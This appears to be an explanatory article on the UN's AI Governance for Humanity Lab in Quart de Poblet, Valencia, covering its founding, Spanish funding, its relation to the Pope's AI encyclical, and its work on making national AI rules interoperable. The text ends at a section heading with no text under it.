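# The UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia

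## What opened in Valencia and where it sits in the UN

The AI Governance for Humanity Lab is a small United Nations office near Valencia, Spain. Its staff study how countries and companies govern artificial intelligence (AI) and look for ways to make their rules work together. The UN opened the Lab on 28 May 2026 at its Information and Communications Technology Facility in Quart de Poblet, a town on the western edge of Valencia. The Lab belongs to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), part of the UN Secretariat, and the Spanish government supports it.

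At the opening, Óscar López, Spain's Minister for Digital Transformation, said that AI "must serve peace and it must serve people" and named the Pope among those looking to the UN for "hope and solutions", according to La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, in *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Under-Secretary-General who heads ODET, thanked Spain and argued that governance has to keep pace with the technology, as the local outlet Diari València reported in *United Nations launches AI Governance Lab in Quart de Poblet*.

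The working part of the event was the first Valencia Dialogues, the Lab's expert workshops, on 28 and 29 May. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported in *Óscar López anima a “actuar ahora”* (2026) that about 60 people took part, working in small groups drawn from different fields. The four workshops covered two subjects, according to UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026). One was interoperability, or how well different countries' AI rules can work together, so that a check made under one set of rules counts under another. The other was how private companies put AI governance frameworks into practice.

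ODET promised UN member states a white paper on interoperability that maps the existing rules and sets out options for cooperation. For the private sector, it promised an "insights report" on what companies do. Both were meant for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, companies and civil society that first met in Geneva on 6 July. That was less than six weeks after the workshops, so the Lab's staff had presumably begun drafting before them. ODET also attached a disclaimer that the documents carry the views of the contributing experts, which are not necessarily the UN's positions. A policy option in a Lab white paper is therefore a proposal from experts, and its inclusion does not mean that any government has agreed to it.

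### Remit and leadership

ODET gives the Lab three areas of work: building networks among governments, industry, civil society and universities; comparing countries' AI policies; and "prototyping new cooperative tools and practices". The last means making trial versions of things that regulators or companies in several countries could share. One example would be a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one rulebook to those of another, so that a company can see which of its documents already answer a foreign regulator's questions. Digital Watch, in *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia*, adds that the Lab will hold global and regional meetings online, in Valencia and in other cities. This remit doesn't include testing AI systems or supervising the companies that make them.

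Ana García Robles, a Spanish telecommunications engineer with an executive MBA, runs the Lab. She spent nearly a decade as secretary general of the Big Data Value Association, a European public-private partnership that promotes the data economy and AI. La Moncloa announced her appointment in *Spanish national Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance* (2026) on 15 April, six weeks before the launch. Her background is in bringing companies and public bodies together, which suits the networking and industry parts of the remit better than technical work such as evaluating AI models. At the event where the government presented her, she warned that inclusion "may be formal, but not substantive" if countries of the Global South attend without being able to shape the discussion. She also said that the Lab's first results would come in July.

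Her line of command is short. The Lab reports to ODET, Gill heads ODET, and Gill, as an Under-Secretary-General, answers to the UN Secretary-General.

The lab's name varies by source. The UN officially calls it the "AI Governance for Humanity Lab". Spanish officials call it the *Laboratorio de Gobernanza de la IA para la Humanidad*, which is translated into English as "AI Governance Lab for Humanity" or "AI Governance Laboratory for Humanity". They also call ODET "UNODET".

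### What AI governance is, and what a UN office can do about it

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company procedures that steer how people build and use AI. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and companies that break it face fines. AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, is an institution. A standard is a published specification, for instance of how to test a system for bias, and companies follow it by choice unless a law or a customer requires it. A company procedure might be a rule that no product goes on sale until an internal committee has approved the test results, and the company can change that rule whenever it likes.

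These layers have grown fast and with little contact between them. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counted the AI standards of the main international standards organisations and found three in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. It also found that these organisations shared no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". A company's proof that its product is "transparent" under one rulebook may therefore not count under another. The Lab spends much of its effort on this problem.

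The Lab cannot impose a solution. The UN has 193 member states and no legislature, and states take on legal duties mainly by ratifying treaties. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly non-binding recommendations to governments. The main exceptions are its decisions on the UN's own budget and internal organs. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but it deals with threats to international peace. The Lab is a unit of ODET, which is part of the Secretariat, the UN's civil service. The Secretariat carries out the tasks that member states set. If García Robles and her staff produced a flawless crosswalk between Brazilian and Japanese rules, it would have no legal effect until the authorities in both countries chose to accept each other's paperwork.

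That leaves convening, analysing and advising. In *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, UN ODET says it advises the UN's leaders on technology trends, argues for digital cooperation, hosts policy discussions that include companies and civil society, and coordinates UN agencies. In a 2024 white paper on AI governance, the UN system similarly described itself as a convener, a platform where states can negotiate norms, and a source of help for governments that lack technical and policy skills.

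In its August 2026 commentary *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, the London think tank Chatham House judged that the dialogue process the UN has started cannot bind the United States or China, where most of the advanced chips and computing capacity are. It expected the process to do most good among other countries, by making their rules technically compatible. The same seems true of the Lab, which has no legal power. It has most to offer governments that want their rules to fit together but lack the staff to work out how, and least to offer those that regard their own rules, or the absence of them, as a strategic advantage.

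The weakness is partly deliberate. The Advisory Body considered stronger functions for the UN, including monitoring, verification and enforcement, but chose to recommend a light network of institutions first. It added that this choice might change if the risks became more acute.

### The UN bodies around the Lab

The Lab was a late addition to a structure the UN had been building since 2023. In October of that year, Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body, 39 experts from 33 countries who served in a personal capacity. They published an interim report in December 2023 and their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The Lab takes its name from the final report and, according to ODET, is meant to advance the report's recommendations.

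The report's case is based on gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. Its best-known evidence, on representation, is a count of which countries had joined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe and its allies.

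These figures depend partly on which initiatives were counted. One of the seven was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could have joined them all. The count also excludes the ethics recommendation that UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted in 2021, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. Including those would have made the 118 much smaller. The count still supports the narrower point that matters for the Lab, that most of the world had no part in the forums where richer countries were working out their common approach.

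The report makes seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel on AI, to publish regular assessments of capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, for governments and other interested parties.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and to spot missing ones.
4. A capacity development network, to link centres that train officials and researchers and give them access to computing power and data.
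5. A global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot afford these things.
6. A global AI data framework, to set common principles for the data that developers use to train AI systems.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to act as the "glue" between the rest.

None of the seven recommendations proposes the Lab. The closest match to its work is a clause in the second recommendation, which asks the policy dialogue to promote a common understanding of how public and private developers and users carry out AI governance measures, so as to improve interoperability. That clause includes both subjects of the Valencia workshops. The Lab's work can therefore be traced to the report, although the Advisory Body had given that task to the policy dialogue.

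On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI, internet access and data, among other things. They annexed it to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration on reforming international cooperation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, notes in its catalogue of AI policies that the Compact took up several of the Advisory Body's recommendations. Three days is hardly long enough for diplomats to work from a finished report, so the recommendations must have reached them mainly through the interim report and the experts' briefings to member states during the year. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. The Spanish government says part of the Lab's purpose is to support the Compact's AI commitments.

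Until the end of 2024, Gill ran a smaller operation, the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. The General Assembly decided on 24 December to make it a standing office, and it began work as ODET on 1 January 2025, according to the chronology in UN ODET's *News and Resources*. ODET is the closest thing the UN has to the AI office proposed in the seventh recommendation, though it also covers other digital technologies.

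In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, which created the two bodies that the Lab is supposed to support. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Compact had called for, as Digital Watch notes in *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. Its 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 for three years, and in March they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The members issued a preliminary report on 1 July and plan a full one for 2027. On paper, their work is fairly distinct from that of the Lab's staff, who study the rules for AI rather than AI itself and its effects on people.

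The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the recommended policy dialogue held less often, with a first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and a second due in New York in May 2027. Governments take part through their missions to the UN, and civil society groups can press those missions to take positions, as Global Partners Digital advises in *UN AI Governance*. Delegates discuss and compare practice but do not vote on rules. The Lab acts as a supplier to the Dialogue, for which it wrote its first two reports.

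The General Assembly voted to create the Panel and the Dialogue, and Chatham House points out that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone. ODET, by contrast, cites no General Assembly resolution establishing the Lab. It presents the Lab as an ODET initiative, set up with Spain's support under the office's general mandate to host policy discussions.

### The UN's description and Spain's

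Spanish officials have described the Lab's role more broadly than the UN has. In its account of the launch, the ministry called the Lab an *órgano de coordinación global* ("global coordinating body") that will measure the impact of AI, partly through risk assessment. Pilar Bernabé, the central government's delegate in the Valencia region, had gone further in April, saying after meeting García Robles that Valencia would be "the global epicentre" of the debate on governing AI (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, *Coordination meeting with the head of the UN's AI Governance Laboratory*, 2026). An earlier notice from Invest in Spain, *UN to open dedicated Valencia Artificial Intelligence division*, had announced research on AI standards and "risk classification", and a Spanish contribution of 3 million euros.

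| Claim about the Lab | ODET | Spanish government |
|---|---|---|
| It builds a shared understanding of how countries govern AI | Yes | Yes |
| It works on interoperability between national rules | Yes | Yes |
| It supports implementation across regions and sectors | Yes | Yes |
| It supports the Scientific Panel | Yes | Yes |
| It coordinates AI governance globally | No; it "supports practical cooperation by connecting actors" | Yes |
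| It measures AI's impact and assesses risk | No | Yes |
| Its reports feed General Assembly decisions | No; it offers them to the Global Dialogue | Yes |

The first four rows are reliable because both parties agree on them, in almost the same words for the first three. The last three come only from Spain. ODET's account of what the Lab's staff are there to do should count for more, since ODET runs the Lab and writes its terms. The Spanish texts are better evidence of what the host government hoped to get for its support. Ministers expected the Lab to develop "intellectual leadership" in areas where Spain has an advantage.

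Diari València nevertheless repeated the broader version, reporting without attribution to the ministry that the Lab would act as a global coordination body and evaluate AI's risks. Within the UN, the Scientific Panel is responsible for evaluating those risks, and ODET claims coordination across the UN's agencies as a job for the whole office.

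## How the Lab was founded, who pays for it and what the Pope had to do with it

In 2025 ODET and the Spanish government made the deal that created the Lab, agreeing to set up an "AI division" in Valencia. Invest in Spain, the government's investment agency, announced the deal in an undated notice. The year was 2025 because Gill, who was visiting Spain at the time, referred to the Advisory Body's final report as from "last year". By 25 September the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, was speaking of Spain's money as already given.

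Sánchez was at the UN in New York that day for the event that opened the Global Dialogue process. He said Valencia would host the UN's "AI for Humanity Lab", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Spanish government presented García Robles as the Lab's head almost seven months later. On 21 April 2026 she met María González Veracruz, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and Michel Bergeron, who runs the UN's technology facility at Quart de Poblet. The Lab launched five weeks after that meeting.

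| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The president of the General Assembly asks Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks on a scientific panel and a global dialogue |
| 2025, before 25 September | ODET and Spain agree on an AI division in Valencia; Spain contributes 3 million euros |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| 25 September 2025 | Sánchez names Valencia as the seat of the "AI for Humanity Lab" |
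| 15 April 2026 | The Spanish government presents García Robles |
| 15 May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV signs the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* |
| 25 May 2026 | The Vatican publishes it |
| 28 May 2026 | ODET launches the Lab |

The Lab's reported location has changed over time. Invest in Spain put the new division at the "headquarters" of the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) in Valencia. UNOPS, which manages building work, purchasing and other projects for UN bodies, has its headquarters in Copenhagen, so the word is probably a loose translation of the Spanish *sede*, which can mean any premises. In April 2026 Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation located the Lab in the city of Valencia, and in May it placed the head office in Quart de Poblet. ODET gives the location only as "Valencia".

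The May version is the most exact, and Bergeron's presence at the April meeting fits it. An outsider would naturally call the town Valencia. UNOPS may have rooms in the same complex, or the plan may have changed after 2025.

It is also unclear when work began. LaRepublica.es' *Valencia alberga el Laboratorio de Gobernanza de la IA para la Humanidad* (2026), a news article from July, places the Lab in the city "since March". But in late April Spanish officials were still using the future tense and described García Robles as recently appointed. She or the first staff may have taken up their posts in March. However, the outlet also dates the first Global Dialogue to September 2025, when leaders only opened the process, so its dates are imprecise. The safest date for the start of the Lab's public work is 28 May, after an unknown period of preparation.

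### The three million euros

Spain's 3 million euros was a voluntary contribution, which is money a state gives a UN body on top of its compulsory dues, usually for a stated purpose and period. Invest in Spain called it the largest contribution any country had made to global cooperation on AI governance. That claim comes from the donor's side, and the field was so new that earlier contributions may have been small.

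The Lab's share of the 3 million could be most of the money or a modest part of it. Invest in Spain described the sum as support for cooperation on AI governance in general, and added that the Valencia division would support initiatives linked to the Global Digital Compact over two years. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation has since described the same money as support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Diari València then listed the contribution among the reasons for the Lab's location.

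Even the whole sum would pay for only a small office. The UN Secretariat normally adds a 13% overhead charge to what it spends from such gifts, which would take about 345,000 euros and leave roughly 1.3 million a year for two years. A mid-level UN professional in western Europe costs about 200,000 euros a year with allowances, so as a rough estimate the money would cover six people, with nothing left for workshops, travel or translation. A team of that size could produce a few reports a year but couldn't run national programmes across dozens of countries.

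It is also unclear when the two years of funding began. If they began with the 2025 agreement, they end in 2027, about a year after the launch and around the time of the second Global Dialogue in New York. If they began at the launch, the money could last into 2028. ODET acknowledged "the support of the Kingdom of Spain" in its launch release but did not give an amount or an end date.

### Why Spain wanted it

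Spain helped set up the UN's AI bodies before it hosted the Lab. In November 2024 Philemon Yang, then president of the General Assembly, chose the Spanish and Costa Rican ambassadors, Héctor Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, as co-facilitators of the negotiations on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Co-facilitators chair the talks, write the draft and revise it until states can accept it. According to *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, an interview with Gómez Hernández in the magazine Envoy, the two finished in about six months, after rounds of consultation with 123 member states and with companies including Google and Microsoft. Their text became resolution 79/325.

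A government that brokers an agreement like this gets little credit if the resulting bodies achieve nothing, and paying for an office to support them is a fairly cheap way to protect the work already done. The ministry cites Spain's part in creating the Panel and the Dialogue as a main reason why the Lab is in Quart de Poblet.

In New York, Sánchez called the Spanish and Costa Rican text the first consensus resolution on the global governance of AI. That is generous, since the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China. But neither created a permanent body, so the text can reasonably be called the first consensus resolution on AI to do that.

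Sánchez compared the UN's task to its role in 1957, when it helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison conveys the ambition, but states accept the agency's inspectors under binding agreements, and nobody has proposed giving the Lab's staff a similar right to inspect.

The Spanish government also wanted to influence other countries' rules. Invest in Spain said the government wanted its model of "responsible innovation" in AI to have international reach. At the launch, Óscar López listed the parts of that model. Spain has a Charter of Digital Rights and an observatory to follow it up. It set up AESIA, its AI supervisory agency, before most EU countries had a similar body, and it held the presidency of the EU Council in late 2023, when negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act. In the week of the launch, the cabinet approved a bill on the good use and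 governance of AI.

Spain explained what it hoped to gain from the Lab most fully in the announcement of García Robles's appointment, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La española Ana García Robles dirigirá el Laboratorio de Gobernanza* (2026). Officials expected the Lab to become an "indispensable" producer of knowledge and to lead in areas of Spanish advantage, but they did not name those areas. Practical experience with the AI Act is the obvious candidate, because Spain ran an early trial in which companies tried out the Act's requirements under official supervision, and few governments could offer the Lab's staff the same kind of evidence.

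"We are not talking about technology, we are talking about politics and geopolitics," López said at that April event. His example of what regulation can achieve was protection from sexual deepfakes. EU governments were then preparing to amend the AI Act, at Spain's request, to prohibit systems that produce them, and López said it would be worth it if a 13-year-old girl in Spain was not "undressed by Grok", the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Spain had taken a domestic concern to the EU, where an amendment would apply in all 27 member countries. It can't do the same through the Lab, which makes no rules, but the episode helps to explain why Spanish ministers put effort into international forums.

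The location was also practical because the UN already owned a site at Quart de Poblet, where its technicians support communications and data services for peacekeeping missions. The site has a conference centre, and ODET did not need to build or negotiate for premises. Choosing Valencia also allowed the Spanish government to bring an international institution to a city other than Madrid.

Sánchez had offered in September 2025 to host the first meeting of the Scientific Panel, and in April 2026 the ministry announced that the Panel would gather in Madrid the following week. The members had already elected their co-chairs in March, presumably online. In return for its diplomacy on one resolution and 3 million euros, Spain had obtained the Panel's first gathering, a UN office and a Spanish head for that office.

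### The Pope and the Lab

One story about the Lab's origin credits Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical, a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching, is about AI. Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and industrial capitalism, and the Vatican published it on 25 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). ODET launched the Lab three days later.

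The dates rule out the simplest version of the story. Spain and ODET had made their agreement at least eight months before the Vatican published the encyclical, and Sánchez had named Valencia as the Lab's location the previous September. On 15 April, a month before Leo signed the encyclical, the ministry announced that the Lab would study interoperability and how companies apply AI governance, the two subjects of the May workshops.

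The story has some support in one sentence from López's speech at the launch. "In times of the Palantir Manifesto and the rise of techno-fascism," he said, in La Moncloa's unofficial translation, the Pope and citizens were calling on the UN, governments and experts for "hope and solutions". (Palantir is an American data-analysis company that works for armies and police forces.) This suggests that López saw the Pope as an ally and the Lab as part of an answer to his call. But López did not say that the encyclical had led anyone to create the Lab, and he did not mention the encyclical by name in the passage his ministry published.

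Nobody else at the launch seems to have made the connection. In its release, ODET credits Spain and the Advisory Body's report but doesn't mention the Pope. Diari València quoted several other lines from the speech but not this one.

The timing does explain why López brought the Pope up. Leo's letter had been out for three days, and he was about to visit Spain. On 6 June, with the Pope in Madrid, the left-leaning news site El Plural published Paco Álvarez's analysis *Sánchez y el Papa convierten España en la capital mundial* (2026), which presented Sánchez and the Pope as opponents of "techno-fascism" and of uncontrolled technological power. As a Socialist minister, López had good reason to present the government and the Pope as being on the same side that week.

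The names may have added to the confusion, because both include the word "humanity". The Lab took it from *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the Advisory Body published in September 2024, eight months before the cardinals elected Leo.

Leo spoke about AI from the first days of his papacy in May 2025, and he may have affected how Spanish politicians talked about it later that year. But the recommendations that the Lab is meant to advance had already been written, and Spain was already leading the UN talks. Any influence the Pope has had on the UN's work on AI more likely came after the launch. On 8 July he sent a message drawing on the encyclical to the AI for Good summit, a separate UN event in Geneva, and again called for dialogue on AI, as the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN* (2026) reported.

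### What the encyclical asks for

The encyclical and the Lab overlap in substance, but they also differ. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) opens in paragraph 1 with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. The second chapter sets out the principles of Catholic social teaching, and the third applies them to technology. In the third, Leo calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and devotes a section to responsibility, transparency and governance. The chapter is about the "technocratic paradigm", Pope Francis's phrase for the habit of treating the world mainly as something to control and exploit by technical means, so Leo discusses governance as part of an argument about power.

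The later chapters go well beyond regulation. The fourth deals with truth, work and freedom, including unemployment, the role of schools, and people's dependence on digital products. The fifth is about war, with sections on AI in weapons, the crisis of multilateralism and the need for diplomacy.

The language of disarmament belongs to this last group of subjects. One section of the encyclical is about the need to "disarm words". In an address on the day of publication, Leo XIV (2026) extended the idea to AI by comparing it with nuclear weapons. He said the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament because any great technical power can affect people's lives and so needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". The comparison cannot be exact, since nuclear disarmament means getting rid of warheads and Leo regards AI as a useful tool. The demand for public control is the easiest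 part to apply to AI.

Sánchez had made the same comparison in New York eight months earlier, when he referred to the atomic energy agency. The comparison is common in debates about AI, so two people can easily make it independently.

Leo and the Lab's staff both favour cooperation between states at a time when many governments are turning away from it, and both treat transparency as part of responsible AI. The Lab's approach also fits rather well with subsidiarity, one of the encyclical's foundations. In Catholic teaching, this principle means that a higher authority should leave decisions to the lowest level that can handle them properly. The Lab's approach is to make national rules compatible, which lets each country keep its own law instead of adopting a single world code.

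In April, a month before Leo signed the encyclical, García Robles said that the future of AI could not be decided by a group of countries or left in the hands of "a few multimillionaires". Her view is close to Leo's concern with digital power, though she evidently reached it without his letter.

But Leo asks for things that the Lab is not set up to provide. Public control of a technology requires someone with the power to refuse permission or to punish, and the Lab's staff have neither power. The tasks ODET gives them do not cover weapons or unemployment. A crosswalk between two rulebooks takes both as given and makes it easier for a company to comply with them. It can show that regulators in two countries ask for the same test report on a hiring system, but it does not address whether an employer should let software rank applicants at all, which is the kind of question that Catholic teaching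 on the dignity of work raises.

A reader who read the encyclical first would expect too much of the Lab. Some of what Leo wants would need laws or treaties, which the UN's member states would have to negotiate themselves.

### Depending on one donor

When ODET launched the Lab, Spain was the only state it named as a supporter. Such arrangements are common at the UN, where many offices could not exist without a willing host, but they carry risks even when the donor behaves well.

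A donor rarely has to order staff to choose particular subjects, because staff who need the grant renewed can guess what the donor would like to read. At the Lab, this is likely to favour the EU's approach. If staff built a crosswalk by matching other countries' rules against the EU's AI Act, every EU requirement would get a row, but a Kenyan or Indian rule with no European counterpart would be left out. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the staff had started with the text that the host country knows best.

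Some evidence suggests that ODET has kept its distance so far. It left risk assessment, which Spanish officials wanted, out of its description of the Lab's tasks. The two subjects it chose match a clause in the Advisory Body's report, which predates the Spanish contribution. A better test will come when the Lab's staff have something unwelcome to report, for instance that parts of the AI Act make cooperation difficult for other countries.

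Staffing raises a similar problem. García Robles is Spanish, and she first appeared as head of the Lab in conversation with the Spanish minister, at an event the ministry organised. Her career fits the job, and nothing suggests that Spain imposed her. Under the UN Charter, staff may not take instructions from any government, and the UN must hire on merit first, with due regard to recruiting as widely across the world as possible. Still, an official in Nairobi or Jakarta who sees Spanish money, a Spanish site and a Spanish head may reasonably wonder whose project it is. García Robles warned in April about inclusion that is only formal, and hiring her senior colleagues from outside Europe would be one of the easier ways to act on that warning.

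The end of the grant is another problem. UN offices tend to hire on contracts no longer than their funding, so good people start looking for other jobs well before the money runs out. The Lab has no General Assembly resolution of its own to protect it, and the UN cut its regular budget by about 15% for 2026, which makes this a bad time to ask member states for permanent posts. The simplest solution is for Spain to renew the grant. But the Spanish parliament elected in July 2023 can sit until the summer of 2027 at the latest, and a new government might care less about a project so closely tied to Sánchez and López.

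An earlier UN centre shows how such an office can survive. The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), based in Turin, began a programme on AI and robotics in 2015 and opened a centre for it in The Hague in 2017, with support from the Dutch foreign ministry and the city. UNICRI relies on voluntary contributions, so the centre's staff had to keep raising money, which they did by finding partners who wanted specific projects. From 2018 they held regular meetings with Interpol, the international police organisation, on AI in police work. In 2020 they started AI for Safer Children with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, to help investigators use AI against online child abuse. In 2023 they and Interpol published an EU-funded toolkit on responsible AI for police forces.

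The centre continued after its start-up funding ended and produced things that police forces could use. Its choice of subjects also reflected, at least partly, the interests of police forces and interior ministries. Some of that was to be expected at an institute for crime and justice, so the funders' influence doesn't explain all of it. Still, the centre illustrates the trade-off in adding donors. An office becomes less dependent on any one of them, but if each donor pays for its own project, the staff may end up with a set of commissions instead of a programme.

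García Robles has a harder case to make to funders. A police force can easily see why it needs a tool that sorts through thousands of seized images. A comparison of national AI rules helps many governments a little, and each can wait for another to pay for it. UNICRI also has a statute and a governing board, so a centre that loses its funding still has a parent institute with a defined purpose, whereas the Lab depends on ODET, which only became a standing office in 2025.

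The most useful protection would be a common fund to which several states and foundations contribute without choosing the projects. Publishing the agreement with Spain would also help, because outsiders could see what Spain paid for, how long its funding lasts, and whether its officials have any say over the work plan. ODET could also have an advisory group from several regions choose the subjects, and show donors reports only when everyone else sees them. None of this would cost much, but the common fund would be difficult to set up because a state that contributes to one gets less visible credit than Spain got in Valencia.

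While he was still negotiating the resolution, Gómez Hernández argued in his interview with Envoy that the world could not depend on "a company, a university, or a country" to host meetings on AI and needed an organised framework. He was talking about the scattered AI summits of the time, but his argument also applies to an office that his own government pays for.

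## Making different countries' AI rules work together

A company that sells one AI system in thirty countries may have to describe it separately to each country's regulators, even when they all have the same concerns. The Lab's first workstream is meant to reduce this repetition. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that incompatible rules raise the cost of compliance and weaken governance.

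Gill described the damage in more detail on 7 July 2026, in a session on interoperability at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine transcript of the session, records four complaints. Companies can move to wherever oversight is weakest. When a system built in one country does harm in another, it is hard to tell whose law applies. Small firms and researchers in poorer countries can't afford to comply with many different sets of rules. Governments with few staff end up copying a dominant framework that does not suit them, or get left out of trade and data flows.

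Compatible rules directly reduce the cost of complying with several countries' regimes. They do little about a company that moves to a country with lax regulation, because that country has no equivalent rule to align.

Some analysts doubt that the differences between countries' AI rules are a problem to solve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* calls incompatible rules "the new reality" and expects the companies that learn to navigate them to shape AI's future. That forecast may be right about large companies, but it offers little to a ten-person AI company in Nairobi that can't hire lawyers in four countries.

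### From a pile of laws to a crosswalk

ODET has not published a step-by-step method for the Lab, but any such comparison has to go through roughly the same five steps. The staff collect the rules, compare their definitions, match each duty to its equivalents in the other rules, sort the differences by cause, and then choose a form of cooperation that suits each one.

Collecting the rules is difficult because many of those that apply to AI are not in AI laws. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, a multinational Indian technology company, told the United Nations session that a useful comparison must also cover data protection law and the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. If staff collect only statutes with "artificial intelligence" in the title, the crosswalk will have blank cells for countries that do have a rule, perhaps in their employment law.

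Countries also define "high-risk" AI differently, which makes their rules harder to reconcile. The EU assigns risk mainly by what a system is used for. According to *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft paper from the Policy Network on AI, a group within the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy, the Internet Governance Forum, Singapore looks at the potential impact on individuals and society, while China's framework considers both the characteristics of the technology and its applications. The same product can therefore be high-risk in one country and lightly regulated in another.

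The crosswalk has to be much more specific than a comparison of principles. Ahmed said Infosys had tried using an AI model to match rulebooks to each other, but it produced only a first, high-level draft. His example was transparency, which he said means explainable models in the ISO standards and logs and other evidence in the EU's AI Act. That is a loose reading of the Act, which covers logs in one article and, in another, requires the seller to give customers instructions clear enough to interpret the results. If anything, this supports his point, because a compliance officer can do little with a row labelled "transparency" unless it specifies who must give what to whom, and when.

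The remaining differences are in wording, method or purpose. When the wording differs, two laws require the same thing in different terms. When the method differs, regulators want the same result but accept different evidence for it, such as a laboratory test in one country and a year of monitoring in another. When the purpose differs, the laws protect different things, and better drafting will not remove the difference.

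Sorting these differences is partly a matter of judgement. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the session about a crosswalk comparing the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI, with a framework from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Officials found that the two had far more in common than not, and Iida attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences. The overlap is encouraging, but both frameworks are voluntary, so neither side risked much by finding it. If culture does explain the gaps, they are mostly differences of purpose, which are the hardest to close.

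### Four forms of cooperation

Once the differences are sorted, governments can choose how closely to cooperate. The main forms of cooperation differ in how much trust they need and how much freedom each country gives up.

| Form | What each country agrees to | Trust it needs | Discretion given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Use the same terms, or publish how its own differ | Little | Almost none |
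| Common technical standards | Accept the same published way of testing or documenting a system | Moderate, in the body that writes the standard | Some choice of method; it can still set its own pass mark |
| Mutual recognition of tests or audits | Accept results from the other country's testers | High, in foreign testers and their supervisors | The right to repeat the check |
| Harmonised law | Enact the same duties | High, that the others will enforce them | Most of it |

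Shared vocabulary is easy to agree on, and it has already worked once. The OECD's definition of an "AI system" is the model for the one in the EU's AI Act, so companies rarely have to argue about whether a product counts as AI in one place and not in another. But agreeing on a definition doesn't commit countries to the same rules, and Ahmed told the session that a shared taxonomy alone would not be enough.

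Common standards go further because they settle how to do something. The United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* compares them with the standard shipping container, which made trade cheaper without a world shipping authority. The comparison works for test formats and file structures, but less well for deciding how much bias is too much, because that decision involves moral views, unlike the choice of a container's size. A standard can spread quickly when it saves people work. The head of the software company Credal told the Geneva session that the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI systems to other tools, had become the global norm within about 18 months. He also admitted that its designers had left out proper controls on what an AI system was authorised to do and had to add them later.

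Mutual recognition usually means that country A accepts certificates from testers in country B who check products against A's rules, not B's. The AI Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with their country. Companies save by getting their certificates at home, but one regulator has to rely on testers whom another supervises. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998, but its section on electrical safety broke down within a few years because the American authorities did not accept the European testers. Methods for testing AI systems are much less settled than those for testing electrical products.

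Harmonised law removes the most duplication but needs the most agreement. Leonardo Cervera Navas, of the European Data Protection Supervisor's office, argued in Geneva for something close to it. He said flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York, though the aviation treaty lets states depart from its standards if they notify the others. Even within the EU, states do not always apply a shared law in the same way. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), by CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, gives the example of the INSPIRE Directive, which required member states to publish environmental maps and data in standard formats. The directive made analysis across borders easier, but even with grants for states that had fewer resources, countries implemented it unevenly and its technical rules proved rigid.

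### One hiring tool under three laws

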